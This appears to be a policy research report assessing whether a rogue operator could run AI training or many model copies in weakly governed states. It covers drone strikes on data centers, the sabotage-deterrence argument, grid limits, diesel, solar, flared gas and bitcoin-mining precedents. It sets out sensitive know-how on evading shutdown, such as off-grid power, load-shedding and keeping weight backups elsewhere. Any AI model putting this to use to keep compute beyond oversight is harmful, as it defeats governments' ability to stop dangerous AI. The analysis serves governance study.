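If an operator rents its compute, the cloud company can close the account within minutes of discovering what it is doing. A weakly governed state is therefore attractive to an operator that expects to be discovered and wants to keep running afterwards. It also becomes attractive once governments make renting difficult. If the major powers introduced strict identity checks, they would increase demand for sites that the checks didn't cover.

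### Attacks on data centers

An operator that stays in one place after discovery risks physical attack as well as a lost contract. In 2022 Ukrainian government data centers were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles. Attacks became far more common in 2026. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative count of 27 by 17 October.

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes cut power and set off fire suppression systems, whose water did further damage. By September Amazon had concluded that it could not restore access to the data and resources held only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had been able to restart elsewhere from backups.

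In October Ukraine attacked three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. One of them, in the Kaluga region, has a design capacity of 63 MW, which puts it between the 10 MW and 100 MW reference sites. The drones' manufacturer said they disabled several of the site's modules (Xinhua, *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities*, 2026). Ukraine then hit a data center of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, next to a nuclear power plant at Balakovo. Five days later a Russian missile destroyed a Ukrainian telecom company's data center, and the owner said it could not restore operations (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*).

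The effect on Russian AI is less certain. The three Yandex sites housed all of the company's working supercomputers, but neither Yandex nor Sberbank has said whether the attacks damaged any AI hardware, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Sberbank said its services were running normally. If the chips did burn, replacing them will be slow. An IT expert told Reuters that sanctions force Russia to import such equipment by indirect routes and at a high price. A rogue operator would face the same problem without a country's budget.

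The UAE is rich and has modern air defences, but drones still put two large data centers there out of use. It is now considering spreading its planned 5 GW of capacity over several locations and putting some facilities underground or inside mountains. Brookings warns that such measures are expensive and may not withstand sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. A militia with rifles and pickup trucks would be even less able to protect a transformer from such attacks.

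However, nearly all of these attacks took place between countries already at war. They show that drones can disable a data center, but not that a government would bomb one in a country it was at peace with. OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects data centers to become targets in conflicts short of war as well. The best evidence for that so far is thin. In October someone tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, allegedly on Russia's orders, but CEOBS thinks the more likely target was Starlink satellite equipment.

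### The sabotage argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would attack a threatening enough AI project even in peacetime. A great power close to building AI far more capable than any human might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and may be able to dominate its rivals. Either outcome gives the rivals reason to stop the project, which the paper argues they could do fairly easily. Each power knows this and holds back. The paper calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

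The paper sets out a ladder of increasingly drastic measures, starting with spying and then covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or spoiling a training run without the developer noticing. Open cyberattacks on the data center or its power plant come next. Physical attacks are near the top, and the paper describes them as probably unnecessary. It also casts doubt on whether a state could escape these measures by burying its data center, because construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

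The argument concerns great powers, and parts of it change when the target is a rogue operator in a weak state. Deterrence only works on someone who responds to threats. Hendrycks and colleagues consider rogue actors too unpredictable to deter and propose keeping chips away from them instead. But sabotage doesn't require a rational target, because even an operator that ignores every warning needs working cooling pumps.

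An attack on a weak state is also less dangerous for the attacker. The United States and China have to consider the risk of nuclear retaliation before attacking each other's data centers, but a militia in a border province has no nuclear weapons. Weak government also helps the attacker's legal case. The United States and some other countries claim a right to use force against armed groups on foreign soil when the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop them, and the US used this argument for its strikes in Syria in 2014. Many states reject the doctrine, but a government that admitted it couldn't control its own territory would find it harder to object.

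The size of the site matters too. The paper's estimate of several hundred billion dollars is for hiding one of the world's largest supercomputers underground, and the paper acknowledges that smaller underground sites are much easier to cool. More importantly, its argument depends on a rival being about to gain a decisive advantage. Nobody would see that threat in a 1 MW site running copies of a downloadable model. The site could still be used to hack hospitals, but governments have put up with criminal hackers in unfriendly countries for decades without bombing them.

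### Would outsiders act in time?

Instead of bombing a site, governments can block its spare parts, freeze its money, cut its power and disconnect its cables. The scam compounds have faced most of these measures. Prachatai's *ทุบตึกเคเคปาร์ค-ชเวก๊กโก่* (2026) reports that since late 2025 authorities in the region have gone beyond arresting the people who run the compounds and begun prosecuting the financiers and executives allegedly behind them. Yet according to the article's headline, the scammers have not gone anywhere. Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails* reports that compounds south of Myawaddy had fast fiber-optic connections even after Thailand announced that it had cut the border's telecom lines.

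Twenty-one months passed between Thailand's power cut and DVB's report of gangs moving to Payathonzu. A 10 MW site with Blackwell chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about eleven months, and a 1 MW site could run its thousand or more copies for the whole period. If governments acted as slowly against a rogue data center as they have against the compounds, it would have time to do most of what its size allowed.

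Governments might well act faster against an AI site than against scam compounds, which few people think threaten the survival of a state. Iran hit Amazon's data centers in the early days of its war. The delay comes mostly from deciding whether to act, which would depend on how sure a government was about what the site was doing and what else it wanted from the countries involved. Early in 2026, for example, the US government shelved a draft rule against Chinese equipment in American data centers because it didn't want to antagonise Beijing, according to Shah and Feldman. For the same reason, it might hesitate to attack a site in a country that China considered a friend.

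Closing the site might not stop the operator either. Amazon's customers recovered because they had copies of their data elsewhere, and an operator could store copies of a model's weights in the same way. It would still lose its chips, its building and any money it had paid the local commander, but it could start again once it found other hardware.

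## Electricity from the national grid or from generators on site

An AI data center needs nearly the same amount of electricity at every hour of the day, whether it draws from the national grid or generates its own. Many small grids could supply a 10 MW site, but most would struggle with 100 MW, and hardly any has the spare capacity for 1 GW. Generators on site avoid reliance on the grid but depend on a gas pipeline or regular fuel deliveries by truck.

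### Firm capacity, lines and transformers

The size of a country's grid is usually given as installed capacity, the most that all its power stations could produce together. Firm capacity, the part that the grid operator can count on when demand is highest, matters more to a large new customer. Solar panels produce nothing after dark, the wind may drop, and reservoirs run low in dry years. The spare margin is firm capacity minus peak demand, and a well-run grid keeps this margin large enough to cover the sudden loss of its largest generator.

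Kenya's grid has little spare capacity in the evening, when demand is highest. The *Biannual Energy & Petroleum Statistics Report Financial Year 2025/2026* (2026), from the national energy regulator, EPRA, lists 3,082 MW of usable capacity in December 2025 against a record peak demand of 2,439 MW, a margin of more than 600 MW. But demand peaks between 7 and 9 p.m., and without solar and wind, capacity falls to 2,446 MW, only 7 MW above the record. The wind farms averaged about 230 MW over the half-year, so the margin is wider on most evenings. Even so, President William Ruto said in November 2025 that Kenya had begun rationing power every day between 5 and 10 p.m. (Kimani, 2026, *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*).

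The shortage lasts only part of the day. Average supply to the grid was about 1,770 MW, some 670 MW below the peak. A rogue operator could shut down every evening, which a commercial cloud company can't do. Training can resume from saved progress, so stopping for five hours each evening would reduce computing time by about a fifth. Kenya's grid might be able to supply a 100 MW site on that schedule today, though the site would use up some of the water and fuel that power stations save for the evening.

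The power also has to reach the site. In the second half of 2023, Kenya's power stations held back 236 GWh, or about 53 MW on average, because the transmission lines could not carry it, according to Khusoko, an East African business news site. Most of this was geothermal. Khusoko concludes that a 100 MW data center in the geothermal fields would have needed new high-capacity lines. This seems too pessimistic, since a site next to the power stations could use some of the electricity that the lines can't carry away, though a site beyond the bottleneck could not.

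Long-distance lines run at high voltage, and transformers reduce it to a level that a building can use. A 1 MW site needs a transformer like those that serve small factories, which dealers often have in stock. The main transformers for a 100 MW site can weigh more than 100 tonnes each. Manufacturers build them to order, and since about 2022 buyers have commonly waited two to four years. An operator that lost one without a spare might lose most of its power for that long.

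A rogue operator has less need of a steady supply than a company with customers does. Khusoko reports that Kenyan customers had an average of 8.8 hours of outages a month in late 2023, spread over nearly four interruptions. The target set by EPRA, the energy regulator, was 5 hours. Cloud customers would not accept that, but the power was out only 1.2 percent of the time. The operator would need batteries to protect its servers from sudden cuts. Running a 10 MW site through the outages as well would take about 22,000 litres of diesel a month.

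### One large customer on a small grid

Suppose a grid can supply at most 2 GW at its peak. This is a realistic size, since allAfrica (2025) gives recent peaks of 1,944 MW for Tanzania and 2,174 MW for the Democratic Republic of Congo. Any power for a data center at the peak hour has to come out of other customers' supply.

EPRA's figures imply that Kenyan households together use about 443 MW on average. If nearly all of the grid's 10.2 million connections are homes, each uses an average of 43 watts, less than an old-fashioned light bulb. A 10 MW site running at full power uses about as much electricity as 230,000 Kenyan homes.

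A large site can also endanger the grid by switching off. Generators on most of the world's grids turn in step at a rate that gives 50 cycles a second, or 50 Hz. If a big customer suddenly disconnects, the generators have more power than they can deliver, and they speed up. In the first moments the frequency rises at this rate:

rise per second = (lost demand × 50 Hz) ÷ (2 × H × capacity of the running generators)

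H, typically around 4, is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output. Many generators disconnect at about 51.5 Hz to prevent damage. The table shows how long a 2 GW grid would take to reach that frequency if nothing else changed.

| Site | Share of 2 GW peak | Frequency rise per second | Time to reach 51.5 Hz | Kenyan households using as much |
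|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 0.5% | 0.03 Hz | 48 seconds | 230,000 |
| 100 MW | 5% | 0.3 Hz | 5 seconds | 2.3 million |
| 1 GW | 50% | 3 Hz | half a second | 23 million |

Power stations have governors, devices that cut a turbine's output when it spins too fast, but these take a few seconds to work. They would easily handle the sudden loss of demand from a 10 MW site. For a 100 MW site, they would probably be adequate on a well-maintained grid but might not be on a neglected one. For a 1 GW site, they would be far too slow. Generators would start disconnecting, and if too many did so at once, the frequency would collapse and the whole country could lose power. The danger is greater at night, when fewer generators are running, and smaller where strong lines connect the grid to neighbouring grids.

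Data centers sometimes disconnect from the grid without warning because their protective equipment switches the whole site to batteries when the voltage dips, even if the fault is far away. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to disconnect almost simultaneously, cutting demand by 1,500 MW. That was around 1 percent of the regional grid's peak demand, and the grid handled the loss. On a 2 GW grid, the disconnection of a single 100 MW site would be a loss of 5 percent.

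Training also causes smaller swings in power use, because thousands of chips pause and restart together. Meta saw demand jump by tens of megawatts while training its Llama 3 models. Batteries on site can smooth the swings, and an operator could divide the site into blocks that don't all fail together. Both precautions work best if the operator plans them with the grid's engineers, which would be awkward for an operator trying not to attract attention.

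### The geothermal project at Olkaria

Kenya has tried to host a large data center. During President Ruto's visit to Washington in May 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced they would invest $1 billion in one at Olkaria, a geothermal field about 100 km northwest of Nairobi. It was to run on geothermal power and serve Microsoft's cloud customers across East Africa. The state power company, KenGen, said it was ready to supply the electricity.

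A statement from Kenya's presidency, *Kenya, UAE Companies Sign MoU on Mega Data Centre*, describes an agreement between G42 and a local developer, EcoCloud, for a site that would start at 100 MW and grow to 1 GW. Epoch AI (2025) estimates the full cost of an AI data center at about $29 billion per gigawatt, so the announced $1 billion would have paid for only about 35 MW, unless most of the servers were ordinary, cheaper ones.

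By August 2025 the first phase was clearly going to miss its May 2026 target. In Doha that November, Ruto told Kenyans living abroad that one data center needed 1,000 MW when the whole country had 2,300 MW. He repeated the point in Nairobi in April 2026, saying "we would need to shut off power for half the country", according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

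Ruto was comparing the grid with the full gigawatt, which would be 41 percent of Kenya's record peak demand. The 100 MW first phase would be 4 percent. He also had a reason to stress the shortage, because he was defending a plan to raise $38 billion for power stations and other big projects, with an election due in 2027.

Financing may have mattered as much as electricity. Semafor reported that the Kenyan treasury did not approve funding for the project. Days later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reported that Microsoft and G42 had asked the government to pay for a fixed amount of computing capacity each year, and that talks broke down when the government could not promise enough. Sandy Okoth of Invest Kenya, the government's investment agency, also called financial risk the main obstacle. In allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller,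 Local Data Centres* (2026), Okoth says that G42 wanted state guarantees for the expansion to 1 GW, which would have left taxpayers liable for a private investment.

A rogue operator would not ask a treasury for guarantees, but it would face the same lack of firm power. Kenya's peak demand rose by 151 MW in a year, and no new power station joined the grid in the second half of 2025. Two geothermal plants at Menengai have since added 70 MW after nearly a decade of delays (Kamau, *Menengai geothermal plants deliver 70MW to Kenya's grid*). Epoch AI found that companies can build a gigawatt data center in two years or less, so even a 100 MW site could be ready long before a grid like Kenya's had firm power for it.

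Nobody has formally cancelled the Olkaria project. John Tanui, a senior official at the information ministry, said in May that it was "not failed or withdrawn", and NDTV reports that the partners were considering a smaller version. Talks about a separate 60 MW site with EcoCloud also continued. In August Africa Confidential described the Olkaria project as suspended, and *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that it was still stalled in September.

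Smaller sites have done better. The telecom company Airtel Africa began building a 44 MW data center outside Nairobi in September 2025 and planned to finish it this year. Oracle is preparing to open a cloud region in an existing Nairobi data center, according to Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government*. These are big steps for a region whose data centers together drew only about 30 MW in 2025, according to an industry estimate cited by allAfrica. Kenya's experience suggests that a grid of this size can supply tens of megawatts fairly easily, but that the president gets involved when a new site needs around 100 MW.

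### Turbines, diesel and solar panels

An operator that doesn't want to depend on the grid can generate its own power on site. The fastest large example is in Memphis, where xAI, now part of SpaceX, got its Colossus 1 data center running in 2024, about four months after starting work. It used mobile gas turbines to make up for a grid connection that was far too small. By the spring of 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines there, with a combined capacity of around 420 MW. For Colossus 2, the company put turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval faster there, according to an Epoch AI note in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Those turbines helped start up 110,000 GB200 chips, which would need more than 220 MW at the power per chip Abilene had in December 2025.

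So a rich company can install hundreds of megawatts in less than a year. The machines arrive on trailers, and a weak state would not delay them over air-pollution permits. But the Memphis turbines run on gas from an existing pipeline. A 100 MW site would burn roughly 650,000 cubic metres of gas a day, and delivering that without a pipeline would take about 25 tanker trucks of liquefied gas daily. Some weakly governed states have gas that oil companies burn off as waste. Elsewhere an operator would need a port to import gas. The Greek company Amaco Energy Group has proposed a $1.5 billion AI data center of this kind in Mombasa, on Kenya's coast, entirely off the national grid (Whitehead 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). It would run on liquefied natural gas and still needs approval (Wanzala, *Greek firm eyes Sh194 billion smart-power system for AI-data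 centres*). At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, the budget would cover about 50 MW.

The operator would also have to obtain turbines. xAI could pay whatever suppliers asked and sign contracts under its own name. Makers of large turbines have sold their production years ahead, and firms that rent out smaller ones want to know where their machines are going.

Diesel generators are much easier to find. A good one produces about 4 kWh from a litre of fuel. A 10 MW site uses 240,000 kWh a day, so it burns about 60,000 litres a day. Fuel use at other sites scales in proportion to their power. The figures here assume that fuel costs $1 a litre and that a truck carries 30,000 litres.

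| Facility power | Diesel per day | Truckloads | Fuel cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 6,000 litres | one every five days | $2.2 million |
| 10 MW | 60,000 litres | 2 a day | $22 million |
| 100 MW | 600,000 litres | 20 a day | $220 million |
| 1 GW | 6 million litres | 200 a day | $2.2 billion |

Running a 1 MW site on diesel generators is routine. Remote mines, hotels and army bases do it, and many of the Myanmar scam compounds turned to diesel too. A 10 MW site is also possible, with perhaps eight 2 MW generators so that mechanics can service some while the others run. But two fuel trucks have to pass every checkpoint on the road each day, and a week's reserve means storing 420,000 litres.

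A 100 MW site running on oil-fired generators would need to be beside a port, a refinery or a fuel pipeline. It would use more than 60 percent as much electricity as all of Kenya's oil-fired power stations produced in late 2025, when their combined output averaged 160 MW. Nobody could supply enough fuel for a 1 GW site for long in a country with poor roads.

The price of diesel is a weaker obstacle than its transport. An H100 and its share of cooling use 1.7 kW, which costs about 43 cents an hour in fuel. That is only about a fifth of what the chip could earn at $2 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for a cheap long-term rental. Average rental prices in May 2026 were well above that, at $7.32 an hour worldwide and $13.55 in Africa, according to figures from the price-tracking company Signwl quoted by allAfrica.

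Solar panels with batteries need no fuel deliveries. Kenya's solar farms produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so a 10 MW site would need at least 41 MW of panels, or about 50 MW to allow for losses and cloudy days. It would also need about 160 MWh of batteries to run through the night. In 2025 the Emirati energy company Masdar set out a plan with similar proportions, using 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock for about $6 billion. At the same cost per megawatt, supplying 10 MW would cost about $60 million, less than the site would spend on diesel in three years.

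An operator that can afford the upfront cost should therefore prefer solar for a 10 MW load, perhaps with a few generators for bad weather. A 100 MW load would need around 500 MW of panels, covering at least five square kilometres. EPRA counts 541 MW of solar panels in all of Kenya, including both solar farms and factory roofs.

Private supply on a smaller scale is already common. Kenyan businesses owned 630 MW of generating capacity for their own use at the end of 2025, up from 450 MW two years earlier. Just over half of it is solar.

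### Taking power from the public

The calculation for the 2 GW grid counts the households that would lose power, but a government may not care about them. If its leaders profit from a data center, they could give it electricity first and leave everyone else without power.

Governments have kept large industrial users supplied even when households were short of power. In the 2000s Tajikistan's state aluminium smelter used about 40 percent of the country's electricity, while many villages had power for only a few hours a day in winter. The Mozal smelter in Mozambique drew around 950 MW, roughly as much as the rest of the country. During Zambia's 2024 drought the copper mines kept running, partly on imported power, while many homes had no electricity for most of the day.

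Data centers can pay more for power than smelters can. A smelter using 100 MW makes about 5,000 tonnes of aluminium a month, worth about $15 million at $3,000 a tonne. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' revenue estimate for a 100 MW Blackwell site works out to about $200 million a month, and even a tenth of that would exceed the smelter's revenue.

In South Africa, data centers have begun to secure their own power supplies. One operator, Teraco, is building a 120 MW solar farm in the Free State for its sites in Johannesburg and Cape Town. Awonusi (2026), in *The grid inside the grid*, calls the result a layer of firm private electricity inside a public system that is still short of power lines. The solar farm's power travels over the public network, so Teraco still depends on substations that the state has to maintain.

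At 100 MW the objection is largely right. A ruler who controls the grid could give a favoured site 5 percent of a 2 GW supply and blame the resulting blackouts on drought. Ruto, who had faced large protests in 2024 and 2025, might not have dared to do this, but many rulers face no such pressure.

The smelters are limited evidence that an isolated 2 GW grid could supply a 1 GW data center, which would be half its load. Tajikistan's smelter depended on a giant Soviet dam, and Mozal drew its power through South Africa's grid, which is many times larger than Mozambique's. Being a large customer did not secure Mozal's supply either. Its owner, South32, announced in December 2025 that it would mothball the plant because it could not get affordable electricity.

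Priority supply also requires someone who can direct electricity across a whole country. A militia that holds one valley can't order the national utility to black out the capital, so an operator under its protection would have to rely on the power stations and fuel the militia controlled. An operator supplied by the national government could get far more electricity, but the government could cut the supply from a control room without sending soldiers.

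## Surplus hydropower and flared gas

Some countries that are short of electricity also waste a lot of energy because it is produced where there is no buyer or no line to carry it. This stranded energy can include the output of a new dam or the gas that oil companies burn at their wells. Bitcoin miners have connected hundreds of megawatts of computers to surplus hydropower, so a 100 MW AI site could find enough power in the same places. But this power is cheap only while nobody else can use it, and governments have taken it back when they needed it.

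### Why some energy has no buyer

A large dam can be finished years before there are enough transmission lines and customers for its power. Kana Television's *Ethiopian Electric Power Earned $475.5 Million in Foreign Currency This Fiscal Year* reports that Ethiopia's generating capacity rose from 4,462 MW to 9,752 MW in seven years, with much of the increase coming from the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile. Over the same period, the share of Ethiopians with access to electricity rose only from 44 to 54 percent, according to Capital Newspaper's *El Niño drought threatens Ethiopian power supply to crypto miners* (2026). The Deep Dive's *Hydropower To Bitcoin* describes the surplus as energy "wasted due to a lack of transmission infrastructure".

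Paraguay has surplus hydropower because it shares the Itaipú dam with Brazil. Its half of the dam's capacity is 7,000 MW, but in 2024 the country used an average of only 2,320 MW from the dam, according to Canal Solar, a Brazilian energy news site. Brazil buys the rest for about 1.5 cents per kWh, so a customer inside Paraguay can easily offer more.

Oil usually comes out of the ground mixed with natural gas. The oil can leave by truck or ship, but the gas needs a pipeline or an expensive plant to liquefy it. Where neither exists, oil companies often burn the gas on site, which is called flaring. The World Bank's *2026 Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report* (2026) estimates that companies flared 167 billion cubic metres (bcm) in 2025, worth $54 billion. Ending routine flaring would take $70–100 billion of investment. The World Bank blames missing pipelines, a shortage of capital and weak regulation,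 and weakly governed states tend to have all three.

### A gigawatt of mining in Ethiopia

Bitcoin miners run computers, called rigs, that guess at the solution to a mathematical puzzle, and whoever solves it first earns new bitcoins. Electricity makes up about 60 percent of the cost of mining, according to an Ethiopian mine's operations director quoted in Addis Fortune, so miners go where electricity is cheap. Many came from China, which banned mining in 2021. Moving older rigs to Ethiopia keeps them profitable for longer, according to NTU (2025), a university in Singapore.

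Ethiopia legalised industrial mining in 2022 and sold miners power for about 3.2 cents per kWh. Kana Television reports that the state utility, Ethiopian Electric Power, earned $25 million from miners in the 2023/24 fiscal year, $220 million the next year and $335.5 million in the year to July 2026. Miners used 27 percent of the country's electricity in 2024/25 (Addis Fortune, 2025), or about 775 MW on average. The latest year's revenue implies average use of about 1 GW at the tariffs then in force.

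The miners probably use close to a third of Ethiopia's actual electricity output. EEP plans to generate 32,134 GWh this fiscal year, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia to Regulate Dam Water Use As Rain Deficit Raises Power-Generation Concerns* (2026). That is an average of 3.7 GW, a third of which is 1.2 GW. Some reports say that the miners use nearly a third of installed capacity, but that would be more than 3 GW, which is inconsistent with the revenue.

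The largest mines are as big as the 100 MW reference site. Phoenix Group, from the United Arab Emirates, runs a 132 MW mine. BIT Mining, a Chinese company, had 35 MW in late 2025 and planned to reach 51 MW. West Data Group of Hong Kong signed a $250 million deal in 2024, and the Russian company BitCluster built a $250 million facility outside Addis Ababa. In about two years, private firms connected roughly a gigawatt of computing to the grid in Ethiopia, a poor, landlocked country that was recovering from a civil war. That much power could run 900,000 H100e of Blackwell-class chips.

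The government soon tried to slow this growth. It stopped issuing licences in March 2025 and moved to block imports of transformers and mining hardware by the end of the year. In August 2025 EEP's chief executive, Ashebir Balcha, said the utility would sign no more contracts and intended to end existing ones. TheEnergyMag's *Ethiopia Intends to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining Citing Grid Strain* (2025) reports that Ashebir called mining a temporary way to earn foreign currency. Yet EEP's sales to miners rose by half over the following year, and by September 2026 it had contracts with 39 companies, 31 of them fully operational.

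EEP raised its average tariff for miners to 4 cents in December 2025 and 5 cents in July 2026, and the tariff is due to reach 6.5 cents in July 2027. Kal Kassa, an advocate for the industry, told Addis Fortune that companies had signed their contracts expecting no increase for five years.

Drought then forced cuts that the phase-out plan had not. Dams supply more than 90 percent of Ethiopia's electricity, and in 2026 the flow of water into their reservoirs fell by nearly 20 percent. EEP reduced the miners' supply from 98 percent of the contracted amount to 75 percent, then 50 and finally 23. Ashebir said that the public and domestic industry came first and that EEP would not restore the miners' power "while leaving our people in the dark" (Yaregal, 2026, *Ethiopia Cuts Power Supply to Data Mining Firms by 75%, CEO Reveals*). By September EEP was threatening to end the contracts if the drought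 got worse.

With 23 percent of its power, a 100 MW AI site would need more than four months instead of one month for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A 10 MW site would need about four years instead of eleven months. An AI operator could pay more than the miners, but that might not protect its supply. Miners provided about 35 percent of EEP's revenue and were still among the first to lose power. A small site would have a better chance of an exemption, because 10 MW is about 1 percent of what the miners had been using.

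The utility can also act against a single site. In September 2026 the owners of an 80 MW mine fell behind on their electricity bills, and their supplier gave them ten days to pay or lose the assets they had pledged. Capital Newspaper's *BitFuFu evaluates terminating $4.1M Ethiopian bitcoin mining deal amid power dispute* (2026) reports that the dispute may end BitFuFu's plan to buy the mine. A national utility usually controls the large dams and high-voltage lines that supply surplus hydropower. An operator that uses this power therefore needs the state's continued consent, even if the state has little control over the countryside around the site.

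### Illegal mines in Paraguay and Kazakhstan

Paraguay has had a similar boom. In August 2025 the head of its state utility, ANDE, said that miners needed just over 700 MW, according to Cryptocap's *Bitcoin Mining Not Causing Any Energy Issues, Says Paraguay Power Provider* (2025). The Itaipú dam meets about 86 percent of the country's demand, according to Hashrate Index's *The State of Bitcoin Mining in Paraguay (2026)* (2026). Paraguay drew 2,320 MW from the dam in 2024. If that was 86 percent of its consumption, the total was around 2,700 MW, and the miners' 700 MW would be roughly a quarter of it.

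Paraguay's legal miners also lost their early low power prices. They paid about 3 cents per kWh in 2021–22, but ANDE later approved increases of 6 to 58 percent, CriptoNoticias reported. A group of 12 companies, including Bitfarms of Canada, complained that the government was changing the conditions under which they had invested. Special contracts for heavy users end in 2027.

Other miners stole electricity. In the border town of Salto del Guairá, ANDE found an unmetered high-voltage connection and seized 2,738 rigs, according to a report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. A typical rig draws about 3.3 kW, so the mine was using around 9 MW, nearly as much as the 10 MW reference site. The stolen electricity was worth about $146,000 a month. Raids since early 2024 have brought ANDE's stock of seized machines to almost 30,000, which together would draw about 100 MW.

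A thief can therefore take 10 MW from a national grid, at least for a while. Cryptonews' *Bitcoin Mining Not Causing Any Energy Issues, Says Paraguay Power Provider* reports that ANDE was losing about a third of all the energy it produced. That probably helped, because another missing 9 MW would not stand out in the national accounts. But the owners could not move the mines when inspectors came, and they lost their hardware. Those rigs were cheap, whereas the chips in a 10 MW AI site would cost at least $120 million.

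In Kazakhstan, illegal cryptocurrency mining grew large enough to strain the national grid. Many miners moved there after China banned mining in 2021, and the energy ministry estimated that unregistered miners were using up to 1,200 MW, about twice as much as registered ones. National electricity demand rose by around 8 percent that year, several times the usual rate. Power cuts followed in the autumn, and in late January 2022 the grid operator cut off the registered miners as well. In March the financial police announced that 106 illegal mines had closed, some linked to people close to the former president.

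Powerful allies protected those mines for less than a year. The combined load had become a national problem, and the former president's circle had lost much of its influence after the unrest of January 2022. A single 10 MW AI site would not cause blackouts by itself. It could still get caught in a crackdown on miners, since inspectors looking for stolen power would have no reason to ignore a site because it ran AI hardware instead of mining machines.

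### How much power the flares could supply

Power from flared gas depends much less on a national utility than hydropower does, because whoever controls the oil field can put a generator beside the well and use the electricity there.

A cubic metre of gas contains about 10 kWh of heat, and a fairly simple generator turns about 35 percent of that into electricity. One bcm a year would therefore give:

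10⁹ m³ × 10 kWh × 0.35 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 400 MW

Only part of this would be usable. Raw gas from an oil well contains water and heavier hydrocarbons, and sometimes hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous and corrodes engines. The operator has to remove these first, which also removes some of the energy. The flow also rises and falls with oil production, so a site that needs steady power must plan for the low periods. The last column of the table shows the 54 percent that remains if treatment takes 10 percent of the energy and the dependable flow is 60 percent of the average.

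| Country | Gas flared per year | Power at 35% efficiency | After treatment and uneven flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq (2024) | 18.2 bcm | 7,300 MW | 3,900 MW |
| Venezuela (2025) | at least about 11 bcm | 4,400 MW | 2,400 MW |
| Libya (2025) | at least about 9 bcm | 3,600 MW | 1,900 MW |
| Nigeria (2025) | 6.6 bcm | 2,600 MW | 1,400 MW |

The Nigerian figure is the most reliable. *Russia, Iran lead surge in gas flaring* (Anyaogu, 2026) compares the World Bank's satellite estimate of 6.6 bcm with the 6.08 bcm that Nigeria's regulator metered. The Iraqi figure, which Enerdata took from the World Bank's previous report, is based on an older method. The figures for Libya and Venezuela are minimums, calculated from totals for groups of countries and from the ranking in the World Bank's *Global Flaring and Methane Reduction Partnership (GFMR)*. For example, Libya, Algeria and Nigeria together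 flared more than 25 bcm. Subtracting Nigeria's 6.6 bcm leaves more than 18 bcm for the other two, and Libya ranks above Algeria, so it flared at least 9 bcm.

*Global Gas Flaring Surges* (Mohammed, 2026) gives a higher estimate, that Iraq's flared gas could generate 8,000 to 12,000 MW. Reaching 12,000 MW would require an efficiency of about 58 percent, which only the best large power stations approach.

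The gas is also scattered across many sites, which the national totals don't show. Satellites detect about 10,000 flares worldwide each year, so the average flare burns about 17 million cubic metres a year. That is enough for nearly 7 MW before the deductions and less than 4 MW after them. The Sarqala field in Iraqi Kurdistan burned 47.31 million cubic metres in 2023, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news organisation. After the deductions, that gas could have supplied one 10 MW site.

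A 100 MW site would need about 460 million cubic metres of gas a year in one place, and a 1 GW site would need 4.6 billion cubic metres (bcm), about 70 percent of what Nigeria flares. Iraq is the most likely of the four to have enough at a single field, because most of its flaring takes place at a handful of giant oil fields (S&P Global, 2025). But international oil companies are spending billions of dollars on plants to capture this gas. The planned plants could process more than 1.5 billion cubic feet a day, or about 15 bcm a year, nearly as much as Iraq flared in 2024.

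Flares can also disappear for other reasons. A new pipeline in Texas helped the United States cut its flaring by 7 percent in 2025, and Kazakhstan has reduced its flaring by 87 percent since 2012. In Libya, armed groups have repeatedly shut down oil production to pressure the government, and during the 2020 blockade most of the country's output stopped for months. A generator running on gas from those wells would have stopped too. An operator could keep diesel in reserve, but a 10 MW generator would need two truckloads a day.

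Bitcoin miners have shown that small flares can power computers. Crusoe, an American company, put mining rigs in containers beside oil wells and ran them on gas that would otherwise have been flared. When it sold the business in 2025, it had more than 425 containers and about 270 MW of generating capacity, or around 0.6 MW per container. These were in well-governed places with good roads and mechanics, mostly in the American West. Even so, Crusoe had to spread its computers over many sites, which is easy for mining because the rigs don't need to work together.

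### From mining rigs to AI chips

An AI operator that took over a bitcoin mine would get land, a building and a power connection. It could not use the rigs, because their chips can calculate only the function that bitcoin mining requires.

AI hardware would cost far more than the mining rigs it replaced. BitFuFu's roughly 13,700 rigs at the 80 MW Ethiopian site have a book value of $1.74 million, or $127 each. They draw about 45 MW, so they are worth less than $40,000 per megawatt, while AI hardware costs $12–24 million per megawatt. The rigs are old, but even new ones would cost only around $1 million per megawatt. This is one reason that the miners' willingness to invest in Ethiopia is weak evidence that AI companies would do the same. BitFuFu can risk losing its rigs in a dispute with a power supplier, but few lenders would finance a billion dollars' worth of chips in the same building.

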